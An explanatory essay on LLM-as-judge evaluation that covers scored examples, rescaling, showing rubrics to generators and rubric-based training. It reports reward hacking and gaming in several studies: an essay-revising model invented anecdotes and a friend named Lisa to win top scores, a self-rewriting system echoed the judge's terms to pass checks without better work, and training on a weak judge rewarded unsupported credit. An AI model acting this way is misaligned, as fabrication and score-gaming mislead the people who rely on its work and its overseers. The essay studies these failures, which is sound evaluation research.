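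The gains may be large because the judges started out weak. Without examples, Mistral agreed with the annotations 51.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Small models in this project also tended to judge responses compliant regardless of their content, at least under one early format. A few examples of violations could correct that habit without teaching the judge anything subtle about the criteria. Experts have not yet validated the annotations, so the gains show closer agreement with Dussert's reading of the rules, but not necessarily with a regulator's.

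None of these experiments had a judge grade successive versions of the same work, so they don't test Rajasekaran's report of reduced drift. The report is plausible because a fixed example gives the judge the same point of comparison in round 10 as in round 1, but a designer would have to rescore old pages to check it.

### Rescaling the scores afterwards

A designer who only wants to correct the level of the scores can leave the prompt alone and adjust the scores after the judge has given them. This requires anchors, which are pieces of work that both the judge and people have scored. A simple method gives the judge's scores the same average and spread as the human ones:

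adjusted score = human average + (human SD / judge SD) × (judge's score − judge's average)

Suppose the judge's scores for 32 web pages average 7 with a standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) of 1, while the designer's average 5 with an SD of 2. Adjusting the judge's scores to match the designer's average and SD changes an 8 to 5 + 2 × 1 = 7 and a 6 to 5 − 2 × 1 = 3. The page that got the 8 is still ahead, so if the designer prefers the other page, the adjustment has only widened the gap in the wrong direction, from 2 points to 4. No monotone adjustment, meaning one that never gives a lower result to a higher score, can reverse the order of two pages.

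Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, used recorded conversations between strangers, who had rated them afterwards. On one measure, the gap between the judges' score distribution and the human distribution averaged 0.69 before adjustment. Fitting a straight line to 32 carefully chosen scored examples reduced the gap to 0.41, and using 128 examples did not reduce it further.

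The researchers then applied the same adjustments to 200 calls in which people booked or changed flights with either a human or an AI agent. The judges' scores for overall success became much more alike, with the average gap between judges falling from 1.44 to 0.19 with the best method. But even after the adjustments, most of the judges were no better at picking the call that people preferred than a rule that always picked the shorter one. That rule was right about which agent had handled the task better 65.0% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another 84.2% of the time.

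Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, points out that an extreme adjustment could replace every score with the human average, which would get the average exactly right but be useless for judging any individual piece of work. Morandi therefore measures the average, the error on each item and the shape of the distribution separately.

To compare methods, Morandi built an artificial judge and used GPT-4's scores as the reference in place of human ones. The judge's scores were 0.71 points too high on average and had a curved relationship to the reference scores. A straight-line adjustment brought the average to within 0.08 points of the reference with either 100 or 1,500 scored examples (anchors). The correlation with the reference stayed at 0.896 in both cases, because an upward-sloping line cannot change it. A flexible curve with 1,500 anchors raised the correlation to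 0.922 and cut the average error per item from 0.359 to 0.320. Morandi chose the judge's errors, so these figures show how well an adjustment can correct such errors but not whether real judges make them. Morandi also warns that no adjustment can fix a judge whose scores hardly rise when human scores do.

When a rubric has several criteria, adjusting the judge's scores for each one separately can change the overall ranking, even if each adjustment keeps the scores for that criterion in the same order. Suppose design and function count equally. One page scores 8 for design and 5 for function, and another scores 5 and 7, so the first leads with an average of 6.5 to 6. The designer's and the judge's function scores both average 6, but the designer's vary twice as much, so the adjustment turns the 5 into a 4 and the 7 into an 8. The second page now leads by 6.5 to 6. Stretching the function scores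 has the same effect as giving function more weight.

### Examples against rescaling

If scored examples only shift the overall level of a judge's scores, rescaling the scores afterwards should work just as well. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 405 answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. People had rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness.

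Without examples, the scores of three judges had an average correlation of 0.081 with the human ratings. With human-rated examples in the prompt, it was 0.122. The judges also used more of the scale. The spread of their scores grew from 32% to 62% of the spread in the human ratings. (This is variation between different answers, which a judge needs in order to tell them apart. It is not the noise between repeated runs.)

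The highest correlation, 0.184, came from Sarvam-M, a model for Indian languages, after it was trained on human ratings and given rated examples in its prompt. Mukherjee and colleagues then tried rescaling the scores of a trained judge that had no examples in its prompt. The correlation never reached 0.184, and with fewer than about 40 anchors it could not be distinguished from zero. Rescaling could presumably change the correlation only because the correlation pools four criteria, whose score levels can shift relative to one another. The examples therefore seem to have changed which answers the judge preferred, which simply correcting score levels cannot do.

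The improvement was still small. A correlation of 0.184 leaves about 97% of the variation in the human ratings unexplained. Mukherjee and colleagues broke down how each method changed the judges' scores and found that at most 3.5% of the change was towards the human ratings. Most of the change reordered the answers in ways unrelated to those ratings. The best result also comes from a single model.

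It is also unclear whose views the judge moved towards, because fifteen annotators supplied the health ratings and the data do not show who gave which rating. The higher correlation could reflect the taste of the people who rated the examples or a standard that most readers share.

### Whether examples weaken or strengthen the rubric

Scored examples probably make a judge's scores depend less on a rubric's wording and more on what its designer meant by it. For example, the phrase "museum quality" might suggest white walls and sparse text. If the prompt includes a crowded, colourful page with full marks, the judge has good reason to ignore that suggestion.

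Experiments have so far measured only parts of this. Lail and Markham's results suggest that an example can reduce noise, although repeated scoring reduces it more. The chemistry and health experiments show somewhat closer agreement with human grades. The idea that the judge becomes bound to one designer's reading is an inference. It fits these results, but so does the simpler explanation that examples help a judge recognize qualities almost everyone values.

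A designer can measure how examples change the effect of a criterion's wording by testing a wording change with and without them. Suppose that, without examples, adding "museum quality" to a criterion changes the judge's verdict on 40 of 200 pages, while rerunning the same prompt changes about 10. The designer then repeats the test with the same six examples in both prompts. If the phrase now changes 16 verdicts and a rerun changes 8, its effect has fallen from about 30 verdicts to about 8. Finding out whether the designer's taste now influences the verdicts instead requires a second designer.

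### A test with two designers

Suppose Ana likes plain pages full of information and Ben likes bold, spacious ones. Both score the same pages with the same written rubric. The experimenter puts ten of those pages in the judge's prompt, with Ana's scores in one condition and Ben's in the other. The pages and the rubric stay the same. Explanations of the scores would make the examples more realistic, but the experimenter should leave them out at first, because Ana might write clearer ones than Ben.

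The judge then scores other pages. The experimenter takes 200 pairs on which Ana and Ben prefer different pages and 200 on which they prefer the same one. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Examples in the prompt | Disputed pairs: sides with Ana | Disputed pairs: sides with Ben | Undisputed pairs: agrees with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 48% | 78% |
| Ana's scores | 70% | 30% | 83% |
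| Ben's scores | 38% | 62% | 82% |

On the disputed pairs, the judge agrees with Ana 32 percentage points more often when it is given her scores than when it is given Ben's. Since nothing else changed, that difference measures how much the judge picked up each designer's taste from the scores. If examples only reduced noise, the judge would agree with Ana about equally often in all three rows. On the undisputed pairs, the gain of 4 or 5 points is about the same for both designers, so it probably reflects steadier scoring or a shared idea of quality.

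A group of independent readers would show whether Ana's influence on the judge is useful to anyone else, such as her visitors. If the readers split evenly on the disputed pairs and their choices are unrelated to the judge's, moving the judge towards Ana would make it agree more with her but no more with them.

The experimenter should also run a condition in which the ten pages are shown with the judge's own scores, as in Lail and Markham's experiment. This would show the effect of the examples when their scores don't reflect human taste. Each condition needs at least two runs to measure noise.

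The experiments with human grades can't settle the question, because none of them compared examples from graders with opposite tastes. But some existing data could. Mukherjee and colleagues have a second set of 1,182 answers, and three people independently rated each one. A researcher could draw examples from one rater at a time and test the judge against all three. The two readers in the Korean essay study who gave opposite verdicts on natural phrasing are even closer to Ana and Ben, although a test with only 30 essays would be small.

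### When the generator sees the examples

Scored examples can influence a generator through its prompt or through the judge's feedback. If the judge in Rajasekaran's loop compared a new page with a high-scoring example, its critique could have steered the generator towards that example's layout or colours. Like the phrase "museum quality", this may have contributed to the shared look of his pages, but it can't explain the improvement in the first round, which came before any critique.

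Copying examples would be a problem if the generator reproduced features unrelated to the score, but a generator may also use examples to work out what the judge scores highly. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, predicted a judge's scores for its own answers well above chance when given a few examples in its prompt. Agreement was about 0.50 to 0.70 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The researchers attribute this mainly to what the model had already learned, and they did not test whether it imitated the examples.

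An experimenter could separate copying from learning by attaching different scores to the same example. Suppose the rubric ignores background colour, and 12 of 100 pages have a navy background when the generator sees no examples. The experimenter shows the generator a navy page with a score of 9 and, in a separate condition, the same page with a score of 2.

If 45 of 100 pages are navy after the high score and 3 after the low score, the score is affecting what the generator imitates, even though color was not the reason for the score. If the figures are 45 and 40, the generator is copying the example largely regardless of its score. If both stay near 12, the generator has not copied the irrelevant color, and the experimenter can check whether it has picked up the qualities that the scorer did reward.

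Until a designer has run such a test, it is safer to keep examples in the judge's prompt and out of the generator's. If the generator needs examples, showing it several high-scoring pages that look very different makes it less likely to copy a single look.

### Choosing the examples

The evidence doesn't support a particular number of examples. Lail and Markham used one or two, Rao and Callison-Burch used three or five, and Dussert used five, but they worked with different judges and tasks. A designer could start with three to five, then compare the results with those from repeated runs for the same money. If the only problem is noise in the scores, Lail and Markham's results favour repetition. If the judge misunderstands a criterion, averaging repeated runs will not correct the misunderstanding, and examples are more likely to help.

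The examples should cover more than the best work. In Lail and Markham's test, a bad example did slightly better than a good one, although the difference may be chance. For yes-or-no criteria, the designer can balance the yes and no verdicts, as Rao and Callison-Burch did. Cases close to the pass mark are probably the most useful, because excellent and terrible pages do little to help the judge separate a 6 from a 7. It also helps to vary irrelevant features, so that the long pages or the dark ones don't all have high scores.

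Who should score the examples depends on what the designer wants the score to mean. If the judge is supposed to apply one owner's taste, the owner should score them and explain each grade. If the designer wants to claim that one page is better for visitors in general, several people should score the examples without seeing one another's grades. Averaging their scores hides differences in taste, so the designer should keep the individual scores and look at the pages where they differ most.

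The designer should set aside the test cases before choosing any examples. Examples picked for their results on the test cases may suit only those cases, and so may a paraphrase picked that way. Mukherjee and colleagues kept every training question out of their test set, and the same precaution makes sense for examples. Two nearly identical drafts of the pool page belong on the same side of the split. Anchors for rescaling should also come from outside the test set.

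People who did not score the examples need to grade at least some of the test cases. Suppose the judge's agreement with the designer on 200 held-out pairs rises from 60% to 75%, while its agreement with independent readers stays at 62%. The examples have made the judge better at matching the designer's preferences. The designer can use it to apply those preferences, but has no new evidence that visitors will prefer the page it picks.

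## Showing the criteria to the generator

A designer can put the criteria in the generator's first prompt, send the generator a judge's feedback on its draft, or repeat feedback and revision for several rounds. Rajasekaran's web-design loop combined all three, so its results don't show how much each contributed. None of these methods changes the generator's parameters, but they can still change the work a great deal. They can also raise the score without improving the work.

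### Criteria in the first prompt

Rao and Callison-Burch tested how much instructions matter when a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reviews scientific papers. They varied its skill, meaning an agent's standing instructions for a task. A judge graded reviews of ten papers on ten yes-or-no criteria, including a penalty for misrepresenting the paper.

| Instructions | Score from Gemini-3-Flash | Score from GPT-5.4-mini |
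|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | – |
| One vague line | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Curated by experts | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Vague line after one revision | 0.85 | 0.74 |

A program collected the criteria that the reviews had failed, and another model rewrote the vague line to address them. The reviewer therefore got those criteria through its new instructions, even though it did not get the rubric itself.

With Gemini as the judge, one revision raised the score by 0.38, to the level of the experts' instructions. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the gain was 0.16 and the experts' instructions still scored higher. This difference is consistent with the revision partly suiting Gemini's reading of the criteria, since Gemini's feedback had guided it. But the reviewer wrote new reviews for the second judge, and ten papers are too few to rule out chance. Rao and Callison-Burch add that the revised skill is closely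 tied to this rubric and this model and did not eliminate factual failures.

The vague line alone raised Gemini's score from 0.17 to 0.47, so a designer who compares a full set of criteria with an empty prompt will credit the criteria with gains that almost any instruction would have produced.

Models can also write useful criteria. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a small model wrote criteria for each writing request, and larger models used them to revise their responses. The revised responses scored higher than direct answers for every model shown. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.864 with the small model's criteria and 0.838 with human-curated ones, although it did worse on length. The extra round of editing may account for some of the advantage over direct answers.

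These scores don't show how much the criteria changed what the generator wrote. Mahmoud and colleagues measure that with what they call the self-internalization gap. The generator writes ten answers to each request with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how probable those answers are for the same model with and without the rubric:

gap = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average log-probability per token with it)

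A token is a word or part of a word. If the two averages are −1.1 and −0.9, the gap is −0.2, and a typical token is about 1.22 times as likely with the rubric in the prompt. A gap near zero means the generator would have written much the same thing without the rubric. Repeating the rubric's phrases would also widen the gap, so a wide gap doesn't mean the answers are better.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that rewrites its own prompts to score higher with a judge. One rewrite adopted the judge's preferred terms, which raised the share of outputs that passed the judge's check on their reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision, the share of its reported defects that were real, did not change.

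A phrase that misleads the judge affects every later answer if it is in a shared prompt, rather than just the answer in one conversation. However, a person can read the prompt, compare it with the last version and restore the old one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), Wahi warns that reading it may not be enough, because a one-line change can alter behaviour substantially. He reports that he ran such systems for months on contracts, legal compliance and code, and that rewriting the judge's rubric soon stopped helping. He therefore recommends fixed checks that the judge cannot override. This is one engineer's account of his own systems, so it doesn't establish how often such failures occur elsewhere.

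### Hints that fade during training

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, used criteria as temporary hints during training, hoping that the generator would keep the benefit once the hints were removed. The generator wrote eight answers to each question. The prompt for the first answer included all the criteria, and the number fell steadily to zero for the last. With 14 criteria, the eight prompts would contain 14, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0. The hints faded out about a fifth of the way through training, but the reward was still based on the rubric.

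On 500 HealthBench questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23.4 before training and 52.0 after training on rubric scores without hints. It scored 56.4 when the training prompts included criteria as hints that were gradually removed, but only 36.8 when all the criteria stayed in the prompt throughout training. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model with permanent hints learns to depend on them and pays less attention to the original request, which would lower its performance once the hints are gone.

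Permanent hints did not always do worse than no hints. On a general writing benchmark, the base version of the same model scored 43.4 with permanent hints, 40.1 with none and 46.0 with fading ones. On a creative-writing benchmark, the instruction-tuned model scored between 38.3 and 38.8 with all three methods, up from 37.4 before training. Fading hints are therefore promising for teaching medical criteria, but the evidence for using them in creative writing is weak.

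### Feedback on one criterion

Feedback can identify what is wrong with a generator's own draft. In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn a criterion into a specific revision. Given an answer and one criterion, the model scores the answer, explains the score, suggests an edit and rewrites the answer. For example, it might suggest adding a step that rules out negative values before the conclusion. GPT-5 then scored the old and new answers on the same criterion.

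The rewrite improved 73.17% of answers, left 20.11% unchanged and made 6.72% worse. Without the special training, the underlying model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved 69.49% and made 10.76% worse. Mistral-7B was riskier to use this way, making 27.42% of the answers it revised worse.

Writing out feedback seems to help only when it includes both an explanation and a suggestion. A smaller version of the system trained to write both improved 73.54% of answers. Versions trained to write only one of them improved 60.48% and 61.57%, slightly less than the 62.35% for a version trained only to rewrite. A designer who asks a judge for criticism should probably also ask for a concrete edit.

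These percentages may be too high. GPT-5 produced both the training examples and the final scores, so it may have favoured revisions in its own style. It also scored each revision on the criterion the revision was meant to satisfy. A rewrite that added a missing step but became tediously long could count as an improvement. Every version of the system received the criterion, so Du and colleagues cannot tell how much the criterion helped compared with simply asking for a better answer.

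### Five rounds of essay editing

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge's scores with human ratings over repeated revisions of 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. GPT-3.5 played both author and judge in half the runs and GPT-4 played both in the other half, with different instructions for each role. In each round, the judge scored the essay and suggested changes, the author rewrote it, and the judge scored the new version. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, including the original.

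The author, the judge and the human raters used the same rubric. It had four items, each scored from 1 to 10: style, depth of reflection, detail, and conventions (grammar, punctuation and editing). The judge and raters also gave an overall score. Two scored sample essays, one from a writing guide and one of poorer quality, calibrated the models.

The 23 human raters were native English speakers with a background in the humanities who had passed a trial round. Three of them rated each essay. No rater saw two versions from the same run, so none could favor a draft just because it came later.

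With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Conventions was the only item on which both kept rising. On the other items, human scores stalled after one revision or declined in the last few rounds. The scored sample essays did not prevent this.

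Pan and colleagues also had a second judge score every version. It was the same model with the same instructions, but it saw one essay at a time, without the earlier exchange, and had no influence on the author. Its scores stayed close to the human scores. Both judges shared the rubric and the model's general tendency to score high, so these cannot explain the inflation by themselves, and something about the conversation raised the first judge's scores.

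The researchers let the author and judge each see either one or three earlier rounds, testing all four combinations. The gap between the judge and the human raters was obvious when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. These mismatched settings contained more history than the setting with one round each, so a longer prompt cannot be the whole cause. However, each combination had only 23 essays, so the mismatched settings may still have had a gap that the test did not detect.

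Pan and colleagues think that an author and judge with the same history come to misread the rubric in the same way. Another possibility is that a judge that can see its advice was followed rewards the compliance. A published sample run with GPT-3.5, on an essay about leading a school choral-speaking team, fits this second explanation. The judge asked how the experience had shaped the writer's leadership and later life. The author reworded the opening paragraph and added two general sentences about trust and motivation, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9.

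The same run also shows how noisy the scores were. In the next round the author returned the same text, and the judge lowered depth from 9 to 8 and detail from 9 to 7. Its feedback also included a request for more information about how the team had formed.

GPT-4 showed a smaller gap between human and judge scores. Human scores lagged in the middle rounds but rose towards the end. But one of its sample runs contains a failure that human raters could easily miss. The original essay offered general advice on happiness, and the judge asked for personal anecdotes. The author invented a lonely semester at college. The judge praised the story and said more would help, so the author invented a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer. The judge then gave the essay 10 on every item.

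Invented memories would be a serious fault in a real college application. The rubric had no item for truthfulness, and a human rater reading a single version could not have known that Lisa was not in the original. Some of the improvement people saw in GPT-4's essays may therefore have come from fabrication.

Both models are several generations old, so it is unclear whether current ones would produce the same gap. The smaller gap with GPT-4 suggests that better models may be less prone to it, but two models are not enough to establish a trend. There is reason to expect some of the problem to remain, since Ansari and colleagues found that current models still rank their own answers too highly, and Wahi's example shows a score rising without better work in a 2026 system. Neither repeated the essay experiment, in which the deciding factor was the judge's shared history with the author.

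### Separating better work from more favourable grading

If a score rises after the generator sees the criteria, the work may have improved, or it may only match what a judge with those criteria rewards. A designer can separate these effects by independently varying whether the generator sees the criteria and whether the judge does.

Suppose a generator makes two web pages for each of 100 requests, one without the criteria and one with them. A judge scores all 200 pages with the rubric. The same model also scores them in a fresh conversation, with instructions to rate overall quality and no rubric. The averages out of 10 might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

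| | Judge without the rubric | Judge with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Generator without the criteria | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Generator with the criteria | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| Gain from showing the criteria | 0.5 | 1.4 |

When the generator has seen the criteria, the judge without the rubric scores the pages 0.5 points higher, and the judge with the rubric scores them 1.4 points higher. So 0.9 points of the 1.4-point gain appear only when the judge grades by the stated criteria. A designer who compared only the 5.8 with the 6.9 would see a gain of 1.1 and could not tell how much of it came from the pages and how much from the change of judge.

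The 0.9 points may reflect a real improvement in something the judge overlooks unless the rubric mentions it, such as contrast for people with poor eyesight. The generator may also have repeated the rubric's vocabulary or copied a look that the designer likes. Reading the pages that gained most with the rubric and least without it would help distinguish these cases. The 0.5 points don't measure quality alone either, because a judge without a rubric can still favor long or polished pages.

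Part of the 0.9 could come from how the judge uses the scale. A rubric that describes every level may spread the scores out, enlarging every difference. If scores vary 1.5 times as much with the rubric as without it, a gain of 0.5 would become 0.75 from this alone. That would account for 0.25 of the 0.9, leaving 0.65 to explain. The designer can estimate the stretching from other pages, made without the criteria. Another option is to avoid the scale by asking the judge which of the two pages is better.

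The designer also needs to know how precise the 0.9 is. For each request, the extra gain is the gain with the rubric minus the gain without it. If the extra gains for the 100 requests have a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of their average is 3/√100 = 0.3, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.5. With 25 requests, the interval would run from about −0.3 to 2.1, and the extra gain could be due to chance alone.

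Two more versions of the generator's prompt would show what in the criteria made the difference. One would replace the criteria with general advice on web design of about the same length. If this also raised the score without the rubric from 5.8 to 6.3, the 0.5 gain would not be specific to the criteria. The other would reword the criteria. If the extra credit fell from 0.9 to 0.4, about half of it had depended on the wording.

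The judges in the skill and CriticGen experiments always had the criteria, so those experiments correspond only to the right-hand column. The human raters in the essay experiment also had the rubric, so their ratings could reveal that the judge was misapplying it, but they were not asked to look for qualities the rubric left out. Mahmoud and colleagues compare judges with and without a rubric, though their generator was trained on rubric scores rather than shown the criteria. The two groups of judges preferred different versions of the generator, so whether judges have the rubric can affect which version looks better.

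### When to show, paraphrase or withhold the criteria

Showing the criteria makes most sense when the work must meet them and the generator could not guess them. If a town wants the admission price on its pool page, hiding that requirement wastes a round of revision. Such a requirement is also hard to fake, because the page either gives the price or doesn't. Broad praise such as "museum quality" is riskier to show, since the generator may take it as a style to imitate.

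Showing the generator the criteria makes its rubric score weaker evidence of general ability. A generator that adds rest breaks to a walking tour after reading a criterion about them has followed an instruction. It may not have taken elderly walkers into account, and it may miss other needs that the criteria don't list.

Paraphrasing the rubric gives the generator the aim without the judge's exact terms. For example, the generator might be told to write a page that makes a visit easy to plan, while the judge checks for hours, price and directions. This makes it harder to win points by echoing the rubric, which is what the rewritten prompt did in Wahi's example. But a paraphrase can leave out a requirement or set a lower standard. If the judge grades some finished pages with both versions, as with any change of wording, the results would show whether the generator and judge have different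 tasks.

Withholding the criteria is useful for comparing what different models do unprompted. It is unfair if the criteria include arbitrary requirements, such as a particular source or format, that a good generator could miss simply because it wasn't told about them. Criteria are also hard to keep secret in a loop, because the judge's feedback can reveal them, as it did to Nowicki and Bhat's writer. To keep a criterion hidden, the designer has to leave it out of the prompt of any judge whose feedback reaches the generator.

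As a compromise, the designer can show the generator some criteria and keep the others for a separate judge at the end. Suppose the designer shows eight of twelve criteria. If the pages go from meeting 50% of the shown criteria to 90%, but only from 50% to 55% of the hidden ones, most of the improvement is on the criteria the generator saw. The hidden criteria might be harder, so the designer should repeat the test with different ones hidden. Repeating it takes more runs, and the generator will miss some real requirements while they are hidden.

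In a long loop, the designer should decide how much history the judge sees. In the essay experiment, a judge with no history was closer to human raters, but such a judge cannot check whether the author acted on earlier criticism and may contradict its own earlier advice. One option is to have a judge with the history write the feedback and a second judge, which sees each version on its own, choose which version to keep.

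## Training a generator on rubric scores

Rubric-based training changes the generator's parameters, unlike putting a rubric in a prompt. The current form of the method comes from Gunjal and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which gives each prompt its own rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trace the method to Constitutional AI, which used one fixed set of principles for every task.

### From verdicts to an update

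Training repeats these steps over thousands of prompts:

1. The generator writes several answers to the same prompt, usually without seeing the rubric.
2. The judge checks each answer against every criterion.
3. A program combines the verdicts on each answer into a weighted score.
4. The program compares each score with the scores of the other answers to that prompt.
5. A training algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters, making answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

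The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which turns each score into an advantage:

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose the generator writes four drafts of the swimming-pool page, which deserve scores of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The update makes the worst draft less likely and the best more likely, and pushes neither way on the other two.

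If the judge wrongly decides that the worst draft gives the admission price, that draft's score rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The average becomes 0.7 and the standard deviation 0.1, which changes all four advantages, to 1, −1, −1 and 1. The update now encourages the worst draft as strongly as the best and discourages the other two, although both are better than the worst.

### When the judge gives credit by mistake

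Mahmoud and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes over a whole training run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the other settings the same. A panel of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded test answers against the same rubrics but did not influence the training.

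The weak judge might have looked acceptable before training. On the untrained model's answers, it agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, compared with 92.1% in both fields for the strong judge. But most of its errors gave credit that the panel would have withheld. These errors made up 10.3% of its medical verdicts and 19.8% of its science verdicts, compared with about 5% in each field for the strong judge.

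Every 25 updates, the researchers identified the criteria that the judge now credited but had not credited 25 updates earlier. They then calculated how much of this new credit all three panel members rejected:

rejected share = (weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

| Field | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
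| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Larger generators had the same problem. The rejected share rose similarly when two generators, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge.

The rejected share can rise because the judge gives more false credit or because the generator earns less sound credit. If 39 of the first 100 points of new credit are false, the share is 39%. If false credit stays at 39 points while sound credit falls from 61 to 21, the share rises to 65%. So the rise means that a growing part of what the generator was learning had no support from the panel, but it doesn't prove that the generator had become better at fooling the judge.

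Scores on HealthBench, the medical benchmark with physicians' criteria, suggest that training with the weak judge eventually made the generator worse. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by update 200, then fell to 0.277 by update 450. The generator trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

The rejected share under the strong judge is harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, using a measure that weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally and has a maximum of 100. The strong judge scored about 80 in both fields, and the panel members scored between 79 and 81. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. If the strong judge is about as reliable as the panel, some of the credit that the panel rejected may have been correct.

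The researchers collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs and sorted them into three kinds. The pool page provides an example of each:

- *Partly met criteria* made up 36.0%. The criterion requires weekday and weekend hours, and the judge passes a page that gives only weekday hours.
- *Unstated content* made up 34.6%. The criterion requires a warning that children must swim with an adult, and the judge infers the warning from a mention of family sessions.
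- *Loose matches* made up 29.4%. The criterion requires the admission price, and the judge accepts a sentence about affordable tickets.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both. The most common error, at 32.9%, was accepting one required part of a criterion without another, even though the prompt told both judges to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing. Models, including panel member GPT-5.4, described and sorted the errors, so the categories also rest on model judgement.

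*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives a medical example of a judge crediting unstated content. A patient asked how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varied by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge passed it.

To see how much a judge's credit depends on the required content, Fan and Yoon had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers that had received credit. One edit deleted everything that satisfied a particular criterion, and a control edit deleted only general statements. With the required content deleted, GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria, compared with 93.1% after the control edit. GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%, compared with 95.0% after the control edit. Some required content may have survived the editing, but a designer can run the same test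 on a few dozen answers before training and read the edited versions to check for this.

### Finding the point to stop

The training score doesn't show when a weak judge stops being useful. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, it peaked at or near the end, even when the score from a panel of three expensive judges had already begun to fall. Developers can use such a panel to find where its score peaks, but many can't afford to run one throughout training.

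The self-internalization gap is a way to find the peak without a judge. It compares how likely the generator is to write the same answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. As training makes the generator's ordinary answers more like those it writes with the rubric, the gap moves towards zero. If the gap stops closing or widens again, training has probably stopped teaching the generator the rubric's criteria.

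Within each of the four runs, the gap and the panel's score had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97, and their best points fell within 100 updates of each other. In the medical runs with the weak judge, across all three generator sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training score.

The method works only if the answers written with the rubric are already good. The panel judged that they were, scoring the untrained generator 0.75 on medical prompts with the rubric and 0.25 without it. Training with the weak judge raised the score without the rubric to at most 0.38, closing only a small part of that gap.

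But the gap can't show whether the rubric itself is faulty. If a rubric encourages padding, the generator may pad its answers when it sees the criteria, and training it towards those answers will close the gap. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, but judges that weren't given the rubric came to prefer the untrained model.

### When judges without the rubric disagree

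Mahmoud and colleagues found this second problem by comparing answers to 500 medical prompts from the untrained generator and the one trained with the strong judge. When the panel graded with the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged the answers without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. (The published counts, which leave out ties, work out at 86.3% and 82.2%.)

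The judges without the rubrics also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers covered more, but the judges found them wordier, less relevant and less accurate. Overall quality still fell with a stronger training judge, but by less. On GPT-5.4's ratings, it fell 2.26 points in medicine with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

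Mahmoud and colleagues call the second group of judges rubric-free, but the prompt those judges received was close to a rubric. It listed the five qualities in the table and described levels for each. It also included instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter answer without any. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they count against the kind of answer that training had produced. Two reasonable standards therefore produced opposite winners, and without human readers the result can't establish which is better.

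A separate experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) supports the reversal in medicine. Two judges given no rubric preferred the untrained model in 65.7% and 93.6% of pairs. In science, however, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%. In writing, both nearly always preferred the trained model. Removing the rubric therefore doesn't make a judge neutral, and rubric-based training doesn't always make answers worse.

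### Rewarding inclusion more than penalizing faults

Mahmoud and colleagues think the medical rubrics were lopsided. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 of them. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular style, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check for errors or forbid something carried only 8.6%. (The rest fitted neither group.)

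The imbalance arises because a designer can list the facts a good answer should include, but an answer can be misleading, bloated or subtly wrong in far too many ways to list. Training a generator on such a rubric strongly rewards adding material and does little to reward leaving anything out.

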